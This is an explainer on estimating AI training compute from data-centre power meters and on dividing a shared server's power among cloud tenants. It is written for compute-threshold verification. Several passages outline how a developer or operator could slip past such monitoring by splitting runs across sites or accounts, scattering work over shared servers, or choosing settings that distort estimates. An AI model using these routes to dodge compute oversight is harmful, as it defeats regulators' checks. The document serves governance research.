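# Power and energy metering as a way to monitor AI training compute in shared cloud infrastructure

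## What power meters in a data centre measure, and how that relates to computation

In artificial intelligence (AI) monitoring, power metering means using electricity readings to estimate how much computation a data centre, or one customer inside it, has carried out. Interest in the method comes from laws and treaty proposals that attach duties to AI models trained with a very large amount of computation. Whoever checks that amount may not want to rely on the developer's word. Chips need electricity to compute, and an outsider can meter it without opening a server or reading anyone's code. But a meter measures energy, not the number of arithmetic operations the rules are based on, and in a commercial cloud many customers' work draws power through the same cables.

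Power is the rate at which equipment uses electrical energy, measured in watts. Energy is power added up over time. One watt for one second is one joule, and one kilowatt for one hour (a kilowatt-hour) is 3.6 million joules. Computation is usually measured in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Each is a single addition or multiplication in the number format that computers use for fractions. FLOP measure an amount of computation, and FLOP per second measure how fast a chip does it. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) gives the example of NVIDIA's A100, a graphics processing unit (GPU), which is the kind of chip that does most AI training. Running for a week at its peak speed of 312 trillion FLOP per second, an A100 would perform about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

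A tenant is a cloud customer whose workloads run on infrastructure shared with other customers. The host is the physical server that runs the workloads, and a virtual machine (VM) is a software-defined computer that shares a host's hardware with other VMs. The operator runs the data centre, and the verifier is the outside party that checks the operator's claims.

### Why count computation, and why meter electricity

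A model's training compute is the total number of operations used to train it. The EU's AI Act sets a threshold at 10²⁵ operations, and a US executive order, since revoked, set one at 10²⁶, which would take more than half a million A100s a week at peak speed. Heim and Koessler defend such thresholds by comparing them with the alternatives. Training compute correlates with a model's capabilities and, more loosely, with the harm it could do. Developers can estimate it before training starts, when nobody can yet test the model or count its users. A developer who cuts compute to stay under the threshold will generally end up with a weaker model. A cloud provider can confirm the figure without learning how the model works.

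Some small models are risky, and better algorithms steadily reduce the compute that a given capability needs, so compute is not a measure of danger. Heim and Koessler therefore want compute thresholds only as a first filter that selects models for closer examination. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025) similarly argues that thresholds have a place in law because they identify potentially dangerous systems early and easily, though imperfectly.

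A first filter does not need a precise count of compute. Heim and Koessler think the exact counting method is not critical because the compute of the largest training runs grows about fourfold a year. At that pace, a 30% error corresponds to a little over two months of growth. An estimate from electricity use could therefore be fairly crude and still be useful, provided nobody is trying to distort it and the run is not close to the threshold.

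Electricity use is a possible proxy for training compute because frontier training uses so much electricity. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry et al., 2024) estimates that a cluster of 20,000 NVIDIA H100 GPUs draws more than 25 megawatts, excluding networking, storage and cooling. A load of that size requires permits, a grid connection and a large building. The paper cautions that finding the building does not identify the models inside it. To identify them, someone has to report how the machines are used and separate AI from the other work that most data centres also host.

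### Metering points from the site feed to the chip

Electricity reaches a chip through a chain of equipment, and a meter at any point in the chain measures the electricity used by everything downstream. A meter on the utility's feed into the site therefore covers more than the computers. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles for Whole-Facility Data Center Infrastructure* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) lists the other equipment as transformers, backup power supplies, switchgear, chillers, pumps and cooling towers. This overhead is expressed as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total energy divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. The paper puts computing at up to 90% of the site's load, which corresponds to a PUE of about 1.1. PUE varies with the weather and with how busy the servers are, so dividing a site reading by a fixed PUE to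 estimate computing energy introduces error.

The utility normally owns the billing meter, so its readings are the hardest for an operator to falsify. Billing meters are accurate to within about 1%, but they commonly record total energy use over intervals of 15 minutes or longer. A verifier who needs finer detail has to install a faster meter on the same cable.

Inside the building, switchgear and distribution units split the supply among halls, rows and racks. The operator's management software collects readings at this level, which exclude central cooling but still combine many servers. The last distribution unit before the server is a metered power strip in the rack. Latif, Newkirk and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node*, used such strips at Brookhaven National Laboratory to measure one server with eight H100s, taking a sample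 every minute. Manufacturers typically rate metered strips as accurate to within a few per cent. Knowing which equipment is plugged into which strip can matter more than this error. At Brookhaven, the server and the rack's cooling door drew from different strips in the same rack, so a total for the whole rack would have mixed cooling with computing.

The server drew 1.86 kilowatts when idle, a median of 7.92 kilowatts while training a language model, and 8.43 kilowatts under a stress test designed to load every component. The manufacturer rates it at 10.2 kilowatts. Sastry and colleagues used that rating to estimate that a cluster would need 25 megawatts, but it would need about 20 megawatts at the measured training draw. A verifier who relies on manufacturers' ratings will overstate consumption by roughly a quarter.

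Inside the server, the baseboard management controller, a small auxiliary computer on the motherboard, collects readings from sensors around the machine. *Where Does the Energy Go?* (2026) used it to record total system power once a second, with separate figures for processors, memory and fans. The total also includes power that is not metered separately, such as that used by the drives, the board and the controller itself, or lost in the power supply and voltage regulators. Some supercomputer makers fit better instruments. According to the technical guide *HPC HW POWER MONITORING*, the HDEEM system in Atos machines samples the power of a whole server blade 1,000 times a second with an error of ±2%. In either case, the operator administers the controller, so a verifier who uses its figures has to trust the operator's firmware.

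The most fine-grained readings come from the processors. Intel's CPUs have energy counters called RAPL (Running Average Power Limit). *What Is the Cost of Energy Monitoring?* (2026) describes them as running totals in microjoules that update about every millisecond, with separate totals for the whole processor package, its cores, nearby components such as integrated graphics, and the attached memory. The totals reset to zero when they overflow, typically after 60 to 100 seconds according to the technical guide, so software has to read them often. *Strategies to Measure Energy Consumption Using RAPL During Workflow Execution* (2025) estimates that the package and memory counters together cover about 63% of the energy used by a typical two-processor server. The share is far smaller in a server full of GPUs.

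Assessments of RAPL's accuracy differ. The guide gives an error of ±5–10% against external meters. Vercellino and colleagues cite a 99% correlation with measurements at the wall, but a counter could correlate that closely with the true draw and still read well below it. Huo (2026), in *TOOLING MORE TOOLS*, intercepted the power rails directly and found that RAPL did underestimate the draw. The size of the error varied with processor generation, architecture and the instructions running, so a single correction factor will not fix it.

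The corresponding interface on NVIDIA's GPUs is NVML, the NVIDIA Management Library, and the command-line tool nvidia-smi displays its readings. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses two of these readings, a running energy total in millijoules and a power figure averaged over one second, and prefers the total because averaging blurs short phases of work. NVML covers only the GPU and its circuitry. *Fine-Grained Energy Prediction For Parallellized LLM Inference With PIE-P* (2025) tested whether NVML readings could predict the energy use of a whole system running language models, and found mean errors of 28.5% to 44.2%. Operators also may not keep all the detail the hardware offers. *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring* (Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues, 2026) used four weeks of production data from 52 servers with four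 H100s each, logged once a minute.

A verifier has less control over more detailed power readings. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) point out in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* that on-chip telemetry comes from silicon the operator controls, and that the tamper-resistant read paths and attested firmware needed to trust it do not yet exist. An off-chip meter, such as a sensor on a power cable, bypasses the operator's chips and software but does not show how much power each component uses.

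### What NVIDIA's built-in sensor samples

Much of the research on AI's energy use relies on power readings from nvidia-smi, but NVIDIA publishes little about how the tool works. Yang, Adámek and Armour (2023), in *Part-time Power Measurements*, worked out by experiment how it measures power. They wrote a small program that alternates between intense arithmetic and pauses, producing a square wave of power with a known period and height. They ran it on more than 70 GPUs from twelve hardware generations and recorded the nvidia-smi readings. They could also compare these readings with an external power meter for the 20 or so cards they had physical access to.

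To find out how much of the time the sensor covers, researchers used the true power trace to compute what nvidia-smi would have shown under different averaging windows, then chose the window that best matched the actual readings. On the A100, a new value appears every 100 milliseconds but averages only 25 of them, so even large changes in power draw during the other 75 do not affect the reading. The H100 has the same 25-millisecond window under its "instant" option, while its default reading averages over a full second. The older V100's sensor covers half the running time. On the GH200, which combines a GPU and a CPU in one package, coverage is only 20% for the GPU and 10% for the CPU, and the option labelled as instant GPU power also includes the CPU's power.

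Yang and colleagues distinguish two kinds of error. The first is in the power reading under a steady load. NVIDIA's documentation gives an accuracy of ±5 watts, but they found an error proportional to the load, mostly within ±5%, or about 35 watts on a chip that draws 700. They attribute this error to the manufacturing tolerance of the resistor that senses the current, so it differs from card to card. The second occurs when software adds up power readings to calculate energy. When they ran nine ordinary programs once each and used the readings without correction, the energy figures were wrong by 39% on average and by as much as 70%. They then repeated each program at least 32 times or for at least five seconds, inserted short delays to shift the work relative to the sampling window, ran four trials and discarded the start-up period. This reduced the average error to 4.9%, roughly what the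 resistors alone would cause.

The 39% figure describes short programs and would be misleading for monitoring a frontier training run, which lasts for weeks. Over so many samples, the moments the sensor measures should resemble the ones it misses, unless the load repeats in step with the sensor's 100-millisecond cycle, so that each sample falls on the same part of the load. With a test load of exactly that period on an A100, the scatter of the error reached 30%. Even then, most of the error should cancel across thousands of chips, because their sensors start their cycles at different moments. This is an extrapolation from the experiments, which Yang and colleagues did not run at that scale. If it holds, GPU energy totals from an honest operator are accurate to about 5% over a long run, and the larger uncertainties come from other sources.

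Sensors from other manufacturers need the same scrutiny. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* applies square-wave loads to up to 512 AMD GPUs and measures delay and aliasing in both the on-chip sensors and the separate sensors Cray builds into the server.

### From energy to operations

Kimpson and colleagues write the relation between electricity and arithmetic as

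P(t) = r(t) · F(t) + P₀(t)

where P is power, F is the number of operations per second, r is the energy that each operation costs, and P₀ is all the power that does not depend on the arithmetic, such as idle draw and cooling. Added up over a period of observation, this becomes

energy = operations × average energy per operation + overhead energy.

To estimate the number of operations, a verifier has to subtract the overhead from the metered energy and divide the result by the energy per operation. The meter does not measure the overhead or the energy per operation. Random noise in the meter averages out over a long observation, but an error in the assumed energy per operation does not. If the true value is half of what the verifier assumes, twice as many operations ran as the verifier estimates. The energy per operation depends on the number format, the data, where the data are held in memory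 and the chip's voltage.

In favourable conditions, a GPU's power draw rises roughly linearly with its utilisation, the share of its peak arithmetic rate that the training achieves. *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (Enskat and Wiesner, 2026) measured almost 3,000 training runs on six types of GPU and found that a straight line fitted each type, though each needed its own line. One additional percentage point of utilisation added 1.21 watts on an AMD MI210 and 4.49 watts on an A100. Predictions of power were off by 3.5% to 13.7% on average, and by only about 1% when the fit also accounted for the number format and the batch size, which is the number of training examples the chip processes together.

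The linear relationship between power and computation fails when the chip spends its time moving data. Enskat and Wiesner found that reducing the batch size from 128 to one cut utilisation from 28–44% to below 1.3%, but cut power by only about 40%. Production training of large models avoids this regime because it wastes expensive hardware, so their results support estimates for a run known to be efficient, but not for one whose efficiency the verifier does not know.

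Latif and colleagues also found that a server can use very different amounts of energy for nearly the same computation. They trained an image classifier twice, on the same data and for the same number of passes, so both runs did practically the same amount of useful arithmetic. The training used 123 kilowatt-hours with batches of 512 images and 30 with batches of 4,096. Idle power explains only part of the difference. The slower run lasted almost 27 hours instead of about five, but subtracting the idle draw of 1.86 kilowatts for the duration of each run still leaves roughly 73 and 20 kilowatt-hours, a ratio of more than three and a half.

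### The four inferences a monitor has to make

To link a power reading to someone's training run, a monitor has to estimate how much of the site's energy went to each host, how much of the host's energy went to each tenant, how many operations that energy powered, and how many of those operations were for training. Each step introduces different errors.

A host's power draw is hard to infer from the site feed because the feed also supplies everything else connected to it. An eight-GPU server that draws 7.92 kilowatts accounts for about 0.03% of a 25-megawatt site, and an error of one percentage point in the overhead estimate equals the draw of about 30 such servers. Adding meters further down the chain reduces this error, but it also adds equipment to inspect and increases dependence on the operator's wiring plans.

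A monitor that has a power reading for a single host must still divide it among the tenants. Idle power made up nearly a quarter of the Brookhaven server's draw during training. The server needs that power whichever tenants are present, so measurement cannot determine each tenant's share, and part of the error depends on the convention used to divide idle power. Chip counters help when each tenant has whole GPUs, but much less when tenants share one, because NVML, as *Optimizing CUDA like a Human* (2026) notes, gives a total for the device and cannot assign energy to one part of the chip. Most of this problem disappears when a tenant rents entire servers, as developers of very large models usually do.

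Converting joules to operations requires a value for the energy per operation, which is uncertain. Calibration on known hardware running known software reduces the error to the few per cent that Enskat and Wiesner report. Without that knowledge, the error can reach a factor of several, and an operator with something to hide can choose settings that enlarge it. The measured energy also includes all the arithmetic that the hardware executes, even results that a program computes twice to save memory, whereas Enskat and Wiesner's utilisation figure includes only the arithmetic that the model itself requires.

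Even an exact count of operations would not show what they were for. This last step, classifying the work, can produce a false alarm, when other work is mistaken for training, or a miss, when training is mistaken for other work. Sastry and colleagues estimate that most AI computing power goes to inference, the running of finished models for users, and ordinary data centres also host work unrelated to AI. The thresholds also apply to the total computation used to train one model. A developer could split the training between two sites and stay below the threshold at each, and nothing in the two electricity records would link them to the same model.

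## Dividing a shared server's power among its tenants

Most cloud customers rent only part of a server. A program called the hypervisor divides each server, or host, into virtual machines (VMs), gives each VM turns on the processor and passes on its requests to memory and disk. Anyone with access to the building can meter the host, but a VM has no power cable of its own, so a single tenant's power has to be calculated. Engineers first developed these calculations to fit more machines onto a given power supply, and more recent ones are mainly for reporting carbon emissions. Monitoring computation is a different purpose, and this matters most for idle power.

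### How Joulemeter estimates a virtual machine's power

Kansal, Zhao and colleagues (2009) designed *Joulemeter* to give VMs the kind of power reading that physical servers already had. It records how much each VM uses the processor, memory and disk, and estimates the VM's power from that use. The simplest method would have been to run a VM alone on a server, read the meter and subtract the server's idle power. They rejected it because a VM behaves differently from one run to the next, depending on what its users ask of it and which other VMs are running alongside.

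The main difficulty is timing. A hypervisor can hand the processor from one VM to another every few microseconds, while ordinary server sensors give a reading about once a second. Joulemeter fills the gap with a model that treats the processor's power as constant in each combination of clock frequency and sleep state. Over a period of observation,

processor energy = sum over all states of (power in that state × time spent in it).

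The hypervisor's counters record the time spent in each state, and the sensor measures the energy used. With enough readings under varied loads, a statistical fit gives the power drawn in each state. The model can then estimate energy use over intervals much shorter than a second.

Memory and disk need similar terms, each based on activity that software can count. The memory term can use cache misses, because each miss sends a request to the memory chips, and the disk term can use bytes read and written. The fit works only if the components are busy at different times, since otherwise one cannot tell from total power which of them caused a rise. Kansal and colleagues demonstrated the separate effects on a Dell server with two quad-core processors by loading the processor, then the memory, then the disks, and finally all three together. Joulemeter estimates one VM's energy by applying the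 fitted coefficients to that VM's activity.

Some of a server's energy use can't be attributed to a single VM. If two VMs write to a sleeping disk, the hypervisor may delay the writes and spin the disk up once for both. The gaps between the VMs' turns on the processor also affect how deeply it can sleep, so even some of the idle energy depends on which VMs are running. Kansal and colleagues suggest three ways to handle idle and shared energy: report it separately, divide it equally, or divide it in proportion to each VM's active energy. Reporting it separately worked best for their application, capping each VM's power.

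Joulemeter is reported to have a low error, but an error that is small for a whole server can be large for one tenant. Earlier linear models had errors that were small relative to the server's total energy but much larger relative to a single VM's. On a server drawing 133 watts, an error of 5 watts is less than 4%. If a tenant accounts for 21 of those watts, the same error is almost a quarter of the tenant's figure.

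The evidence that Joulemeter was useful comes from power capping. Kansal and colleagues used records from several thousand production servers to estimate that it would recover savings of 13% to 27% in the power capacity an operator has to install, and add another 8% to 12%. Power capping tolerates metering error better than estimating how much a customer has computed, because a cap can include a margin for that error. The project's web page, Microsoft Research's *Joulemeter* (2010), now lists the public release as deprecated.

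### Who is responsible for idle power

*WattScope* (Guan, Bashir and colleagues, 2023) measured a server that drew 105 watts when idle and 175 watts at full load. Suppose its power rises linearly with processor use and two tenants share it, with A using 30% of the processor and B using 10%. Full load adds 70 watts to the idle draw, so A's work adds 21 watts, B's adds 7, and the meter reads 133 watts. Three common conventions give A very different shares of that reading.

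| Treatment of idle power | A's share | B's share | A's share after B leaves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out (marginal power only) | 21 W | 7 W | 21 W |
| Divide it equally | 73.5 W | 59.5 W | 126 W |
| Divide it by processor use | 99.75 W | 33.25 W | 126 W |

A does the same work throughout, but under the last convention the power attributed to it rises from 99.75 to 126 watts when B leaves, because A is also assigned B's share of the idle power.

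More measurements would not show which convention is right. Testing every combination of tenants would give 105 watts with neither, 126 with A alone, 112 with B alone and 133 with both, and all three conventions are consistent with these readings. The server stops drawing the 105 watts only when it is switched off, which requires both tenants to leave. Guan and colleagues call the allocation of this idle power largely a subjective policy choice. They put idle draw at 30% to 70% of peak for most servers, so the choice applies to a large share of a server's power.

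An operator can make the figures steadier by dividing idle power according to what each tenant has reserved and assigning the share for unrented capacity to itself. If A has reserved half the server, its figure is then 73.5 watts whether or not B is on the server. This way of dividing idle power is still a convention.

Carbon accounts usually have to assign all the energy to someone. A monitor counting operations has good reason to use marginal power instead, because it has to subtract overhead, which includes idle power. If it took A's 99.75 watts from a carbon report and treated all of it as power used for arithmetic, it would overestimate A's operations by a factor of 4.75.

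Subtracting idle power also requires a stable figure for it, but even idle tenants can change that figure. Tadesse, Chiasserini and Malandrino (2018), in *Characterizing the Power Cost of Virtualization Environments*, connected an external power meter to a laptop and started a growing number of idle VMs. Each one increased the power draw. Idle containers, which share the host's operating system instead of running their own as VMs do, added a small overhead that did not grow with their number. When VMs and containers tested prime numbers, they used the same processor time and nearly the same power, but the containers tested more numbers because the VMs spent part of their processor time on virtualisation. The size of the effect may differ on cloud servers, which use different hypervisors from the desktop program in this test.

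### Why a tenant's marginal power depends on its neighbours

The example above assumes that power rises in a straight line with processor use, but this is only approximately true of real servers. When Guan and colleagues replayed samples of cloud workloads on their server, power followed a curve. Hè, Friedman and Rekatsinas (2023) note in *ENERGAT* that the curve gradually flattens as the processor gets busier. A tenant therefore adds more to the power draw of an empty server than to that of a busy one.

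Tenants also compete for shared parts of the machine. A processor's cores usually share a large cache, which stores recently used data on the chip. If B's data push A's out of the cache, A has to fetch its data again from main memory, which uses more energy and leaves A's cores waiting. A waiting core still counts as busy in most usage statistics, but it draws less power than one doing arithmetic. A's power can therefore rise or fall, and its job can take longer, without any change to A's program. Once tenants are using all the available memory bandwidth, another memory-heavy tenant mostly slows the others down and adds little to the server's power draw.

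Suppose A still adds 21 watts when it is alone and B still adds 7, but together they add 24 watts instead of 28. A's marginal power is 21 watts if A was there first, which leaves 3 for B, but only 17 if B was there first. Nothing about the finished work favours either order for attributing the power.

The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 for dividing what a group achieves jointly, resolves this by averaging the power each tenant adds over every order in which the tenants could have arrived. A's share is the average of 21 and 17, or 19 watts, and B's is the average of 7 and 3, or 5 watts. The two shares add up to the 24 watts the tenants caused. The Shapley value is the only rule that always divides the whole total, gives equal shares to tenants with identical effects, assigns nothing to a tenant that never adds any power, and gives each tenant the same total whether parts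 of the power, such as processor and memory power, are divided separately or together.

Even so, the Shapley value doesn't settle how to divide idle power, because someone must first decide whether to compare against a server that is off or one that is on but idle. If the server would be off without any tenants, the first to arrive adds the full 105 watts of idle power. In the original straight-line example, averaging over both orders of arrival then gives A 73.5 watts, the same as dividing idle power equally. If the server would be on anyway, A's Shapley value is 21 watts.

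The amount of computation also grows quickly with the number of tenants, because the method requires the server's power for every possible group of them. There are four groups for two tenants, 1,024 for ten and more than a trillion for 40, which is about the average number of jobs per server in Guan and colleagues' largest test. A provider cannot remove paying customers to measure each group, so it would have to estimate the power of most groups with a model. It can also sample a few thousand arrival orders at random instead of using them all. Taking more samples reduces the sampling error but not any error in the power model.

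### What EnergAt, WattScope and Kepler changed

Researchers have since built tools that need less instrumentation or work better on shared servers. No instrument can measure a tenant's true power, so each team checked its tools against a substitute, and the error figures are not comparable.

EnergAt, a tool that Hè and colleagues built, divides the readings of Intel's built-in energy counters among individual threads, separate strands of work within a program. It does this separately for each processor chip in the server, whereas earlier tools pooled the chips. In their example, a task uses 30 of the 100 seconds of processor time on a chip that consumed 30 joules, and 180 of the 200 seconds on a chip that consumed 50. The task's share is 54 joules when calculated chip by chip and 56 when the chips are pooled. The gap can be much wider when load and energy use are less evenly spread.

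Hè and colleagues tested EnergAt on a two-processor server with artificial workloads that stressed the processor, the memory or both, running each for an hour and averaging over five runs. They could not check any single program's figure, so they attributed energy to every job on the machine separately and compared the sum with the measured total. The two differed by 4.52% on average. They acknowledge that this test cannot validate individual shares. An error that moved 10 watts from one tenant to another would not change the sum.

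Another test started a second copy of a workload alongside the first. EnergAt's energy estimate for the first copy hardly changed, while the existing tools' estimates changed substantially. A steady estimate is desirable for billing, but it is weaker evidence of accuracy, because competition for caches and memory can change how much energy a program actually uses.

EnergAt also covers only the processors and memory. Intel's counters captured just 30% to 40% of the total power on the server that Guan and colleagues measured. Tracking one application with EnergAt adds about 6.5% to energy use. Its published formula assigns all of a processor's static power, the part that does not vary with load, to the program under study. That may suit a developer measuring one program, but applying the formula to every tenant would count the static power once per tenant.

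WattScope requires no software on the server. It adapts a technique that identifies appliances in a building, such as refrigerators, from their patterns in the readings of a single electricity meter. A neural network takes the server's last 100 power readings and estimates how much power one job is using. Guan and colleagues tested it on records from 1,100 Google servers, each running about 40 jobs, with readings every five minutes. The error averaged about 9% of a job's mean power. It was 10% or less for 69% of the jobs and more than 20% for about 8%.

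Those results depend partly on how steady cloud jobs tend to be. In a smaller test with five jobs on one server, WattScope's error averaged 22.4%. Assuming that each job always draws its average power gave an error of 32.5%, so the neural network reduced the error by about a third. Accuracy was worst for jobs whose power varied a lot without a regular pattern. A tenant trying to avoid detection could presumably make its power use vary in this way, although Guan and colleagues did not test deliberate evasion.

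The reference values were also partly artificial. Guan and colleagues found no public data on the power of individual VMs, so they used a power model to convert recorded processor and memory use into watts. The test therefore measures how well WattScope separates overlapping power curves, but not any error in the model that produced them. In most of the tests, WattScope's network had also trained on data from the same application. Of the three tools, WattScope comes closest to what an outside verifier could use, because it works from an external meter. However, it still needs data from the operator's scheduling software on the number and type of jobs running.

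Kepler is an open-source tool for Kubernetes, which many cloud operators use to manage containers. Kubernetes itself uses power to start containers, connect them to networks and manage their storage, and it uses more when tenants are active. In *A Robust Power Model Training Framework*, Choochotkaew, Wang and colleagues (2024) developed a way for Kepler to separate out this background power. They fit a model of the whole server's power and use it to predict what the server would draw without the tenant's container. They then subtract this prediction from the measured power and train a second model to predict the remainder from the container's activity.

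The background work can be substantial. They estimated that when the Coremark processor benchmark ran, background power increased by more than twice its previous level. A monitor that measured idle power beforehand and attributed everything above it to the tenant would have included this increase in the tenant's share.

Choochotkaew and colleagues ran three sets of benchmarks on a server at two clock speeds and inside a VM, then trained models on some combinations and tested them on others. The average error was about half that of the methods they compared. However, the target values were estimates of a container's power after subtracting the background, so the test is better evidence that the method is consistent across machines and workloads than that its figures are correct. The trained model can also run where no power meter is available, which helps cloud customers, who usually cannot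 read the host's counters. But a verifier using it would be relying on activity counts from the operator's software, with no physical measurement to check them.

### Splitting a GPU's power among tenants

GPUs account for most of the power in an AI server, and a cloud provider can share one GPU in several ways. Time-slicing gives each tenant the whole chip in short turns. NVIDIA's Multi-Process Service lets several programs run on the chip at once. Multi-Instance GPU (MIG) divides the chip into hardware partitions, each with its own cores and memory. Only MIG fully isolates the tenants' performance and memory from each other, according to *On the Partitioning of GPU Power among Multi-Instances* (Vamja, Ray and colleagues, 2025). An A100 has seven slices of computing cores, which the operator can combine into partitions of one, two, three, four or seven. The chip reports activity for each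 partition but power only for the whole GPU.

Vamja and colleagues hoped to find a formula simple enough to build into the GPU's driver. Such a formula would work only if the power drawn by separate workloads added up. To test this, they ran two programs together, one using the GPU's 32-bit arithmetic cores and the other its 64-bit cores, and kept all the data on the chip to minimise the effect of memory. The programs drew much less power together than the sum predicted from their separate measurements. The shortfall was smaller when both programs used the same kind of core. They concluded that a simple formula would not work on the GPUs they tested.

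Their method treats idle and active power separately. An A100 draws about 85 watts when idle and 400 to 450 at its peak. The method divides the idle power by partition size, counting only partitions that have work. If only a two-slice and a three-slice partition had work, their idle shares would be 34 and 51 watts. If the three-slice tenant left, the other's share would rise to 85 watts, the same effect as on the shared server.

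To divide active power, Vamja and colleagues trained models to predict a GPU's power from its activity, then applied them to each partition. In one test, two language models answered queries on a two-slice and a three-slice partition. The predictions for the two partitions added up to far more than the GPU drew, with an average error of about 40%. The researchers then scaled the predictions so that their sum matched the measured power. This guarantees the right total, but they note that they have no true values for the individual partitions to show whether the division is fair.

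They therefore checked whether one tenant's figure stayed the same when another's workload changed. With a general model, the two-slice tenant's figure rose when the three-slice tenant became active. It stayed much steadier when they trained a new model while the workloads were running, using separate activity data for each partition. Training a new model this way takes too long for live readings. A verifier checking last month's records would not need live readings, but would need those records to include the activity data from each partition.

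With time-slicing, only one tenant uses the chip at any moment, so in principle a fast enough meter could assign all the power to that tenant. But the turns typically last a few milliseconds, too short for the A100's built-in sensor to measure separately. Vamja and colleagues expect their method to carry over to time-slicing and the Multi-Process Service with minimal changes, but they tested it only on MIG partitions.

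The size of a partition may be more useful to a monitor than its estimated power. *Performance Isolation for Inference Processes in Edge GPU Systems* (2026) found that smaller partitions limit the maximum power a tenant can draw but run more slowly. A partition covering the full GPU also drew slightly less power, and ran slightly slower, than the same GPU without MIG. Partition size also limits arithmetic speed. A tenant with two of an A100's seven slices has at most two-sevenths of the GPU's peak speed, or about 89 trillion operations per second, whatever its estimated share of the power.

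### How far renting whole servers removes the problem

Partitioning is meant for jobs too small to fill a GPU, whereas large training runs spread one model over thousands of GPUs that constantly exchange results. For these runs, the largest cloud providers offer machines with eight H100s, which is all the GPUs in a standard server of this kind. Examples are Amazon's p5.48xlarge, Microsoft's ND H100 v5 and Google's A3 Mega. However, Amazon's p5.4xlarge and the smallest of Google's A3 High machines have a single H100, so a monitor cannot assume that every customer using these chips has a server to itself.

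When one tenant rents the whole server, the host's entire meter reading can be attributed to that tenant, so the monitor needs no power model to divide it. No other tenant shares the idle power or competes for the caches. For the eight-GPU server at Brookhaven, the marginal power, which is the median draw during training minus the idle draw, is about 6.06 kilowatts. The monitor still needs to know who was renting which server and when, which normally means relying on the operator's records.

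Network switches, storage systems and cooling still serve many servers at once, and dividing their power among tenants raises the same questions as dividing a host's idle power. A monitor estimating operations can avoid most of these questions if it meters the servers directly and leaves out the shared equipment, but not if it has only a reading for the whole building.

An operator that knows the tenant may also still not know the developer. A company can rent whole servers and use them to train or run models for its own customers. The company's software then divides the servers among those customers, and the operator may be unable to see how. A developer could also rent through several accounts. Each server would then have a single tenant and an accurate power record, but adding up the developer's computation would require knowing who was behind each account.

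A developer could instead try to hide a large run by scattering it over many shared servers. At 40% utilisation, 10²⁵ operations would keep about 10,000 A100s busy for three months. If the developer rented that many GPUs in small groups, the links between them would be slower than in a purpose-built cluster, so training would probably take longer and cost more. This makes scattering commercially unattractive, but a developer willing to pay to avoid a threshold might still do it.

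## What happens to the power record when workloads move between servers

To divide a host's power among its tenants, a monitor has to know which tenants were on it. In a large cloud, the tenants on a host can change by the hour because operators move running work between servers to save electricity, repair hardware or make room for a higher-priority customer. After a move, the tenant's energy use is split between two meters' records.

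### Why operators pack work onto fewer servers

Consolidation packs workloads onto fewer hosts so that the operator can switch the others off or leave them idle. It saves electricity because idle servers still draw a lot of power. *A Taxonomy and Survey of Energy-Efficient Data Centers and Cloud Computing Systems* (Beloglazov, Buyya and colleagues, 2010) puts idle draw at more than 70% of peak, above the range that Guan and colleagues later gave.

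A program called the scheduler chooses a host for each VM. Khan, Tian and Buyya (2021), in *Machine Learning (ML)-Centric Resource Management in Cloud Computing*, note that finding the best arrangement is an NP-complete problem, meaning no known method is sure to solve it quickly when there are many servers. Schedulers therefore approximate. Some move VMs when a host's load crosses a fixed threshold, but the move can be needless if the load drops again straight away. Others use machine learning to predict load from past records. The scheduler in *Multi-objective, Decentralized Dynamic Virtual Machine Consolidation using ACO Metaheuristic in Computing Clouds* (2017) also estimates how much data each move would send, how much downtime it would cause and how much energy it would use.

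Decisions to move workloads between servers depend on the load from all nearby tenants, so a verifier who knows everything about one tenant's work still cannot deduce where it ran.

### How a running virtual machine changes host

Live migration moves a VM to another host with little or no interruption. Strunk and Dargie's *Does Live Migration of Virtual Machines cost Energy?* describes the usual method, called pre-copy. The hypervisor copies the VM's memory to the new host while the VM keeps running on the old one. The VM changes some memory pages after the hypervisor has sent them, so each later round resends the pages that changed during the previous one. A VM that writes quickly could keep this going indefinitely, so the hypervisor stops once few pages changed in the last round, or once it reaches a limit on rounds or on data sent. It then pauses the VM, sends the remaining pages and the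 processor's state, and resumes the VM on the new host.

A VM typically pauses for much less than a second during live migration, according to Google Cloud's *Live migration process during maintenance events*. The old host may keep forwarding network traffic for a while afterwards. Copying the VM also uses processor time on both hosts, according to *Cost of Virtual Machine Live Migration in Clouds* (2011), and the VM may run slowly at first because the new host's cache holds none of its data.

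Strunk and Dargie measured the energy used to move a virtual machine (VM) between servers. They connected a power analyser to each of two small servers with two-core processors and 4 gigabytes of memory, and moved one VM back and forth 25 times for each combination of memory size and network speed. The servers did nothing else, and each drew about 25 watts when idle. For each migration, they subtracted both servers' idle power from the measured power and multiplied the difference by the time the move took.

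| Memory in use | Energy and time at 10 MB/s | Energy and time at 100 MB/s |
|---|---|---|
| 800 MB | 732 J, 90 s | 203 J, 10 s |
| 1,800 MB | 1,593 J, 190 s | 539 J, 20 s |
| 2,700 MB | 2,662 J, 280 s | 908 J, 30 s |

The faster network raised the servers' power during the copying but shortened the copying so much that the energy used fell by about two-thirds. The move that used the most energy took 0.74 watt-hours, less than one of these servers uses in two minutes of idling. The test VM merely held data in memory, so the hypervisor had to resend almost nothing, and a busy VM would take more energy to move. At the highest measured rate, about one joule per megabyte, moving a VM with 100 gigabytes in use would take roughly 28 watt-hours. That is a crude extrapolation from old, small machines, but it suggests that the energy of the move is a minor problem for a monitor. The larger problem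 is that a different meter records the tenant's consumption after the move.

### A 100-hour job behind two meters

Suppose tenants A and B, who shared a server in the earlier example, start on separate hosts of the same kind, each drawing 105 watts when idle. A runs a 100-hour job that adds 21 watts to host 1, and B adds 7 watts to host 2 throughout. After 40 hours, the scheduler moves A's job to host 2 and switches host 1 off. Each host has its own meter, and a third meter sits on the cable that feeds both. The meter readings below leave out the small amount of energy used by the move.

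| Meter | First 40 hours | Last 60 hours | Total energy | Energy A's job added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Host 1 | 126 W | 0 W | 5.04 kWh | 0.84 kWh |
| Host 2 | 112 W | 133 W | 12.46 kWh | 1.26 kWh |
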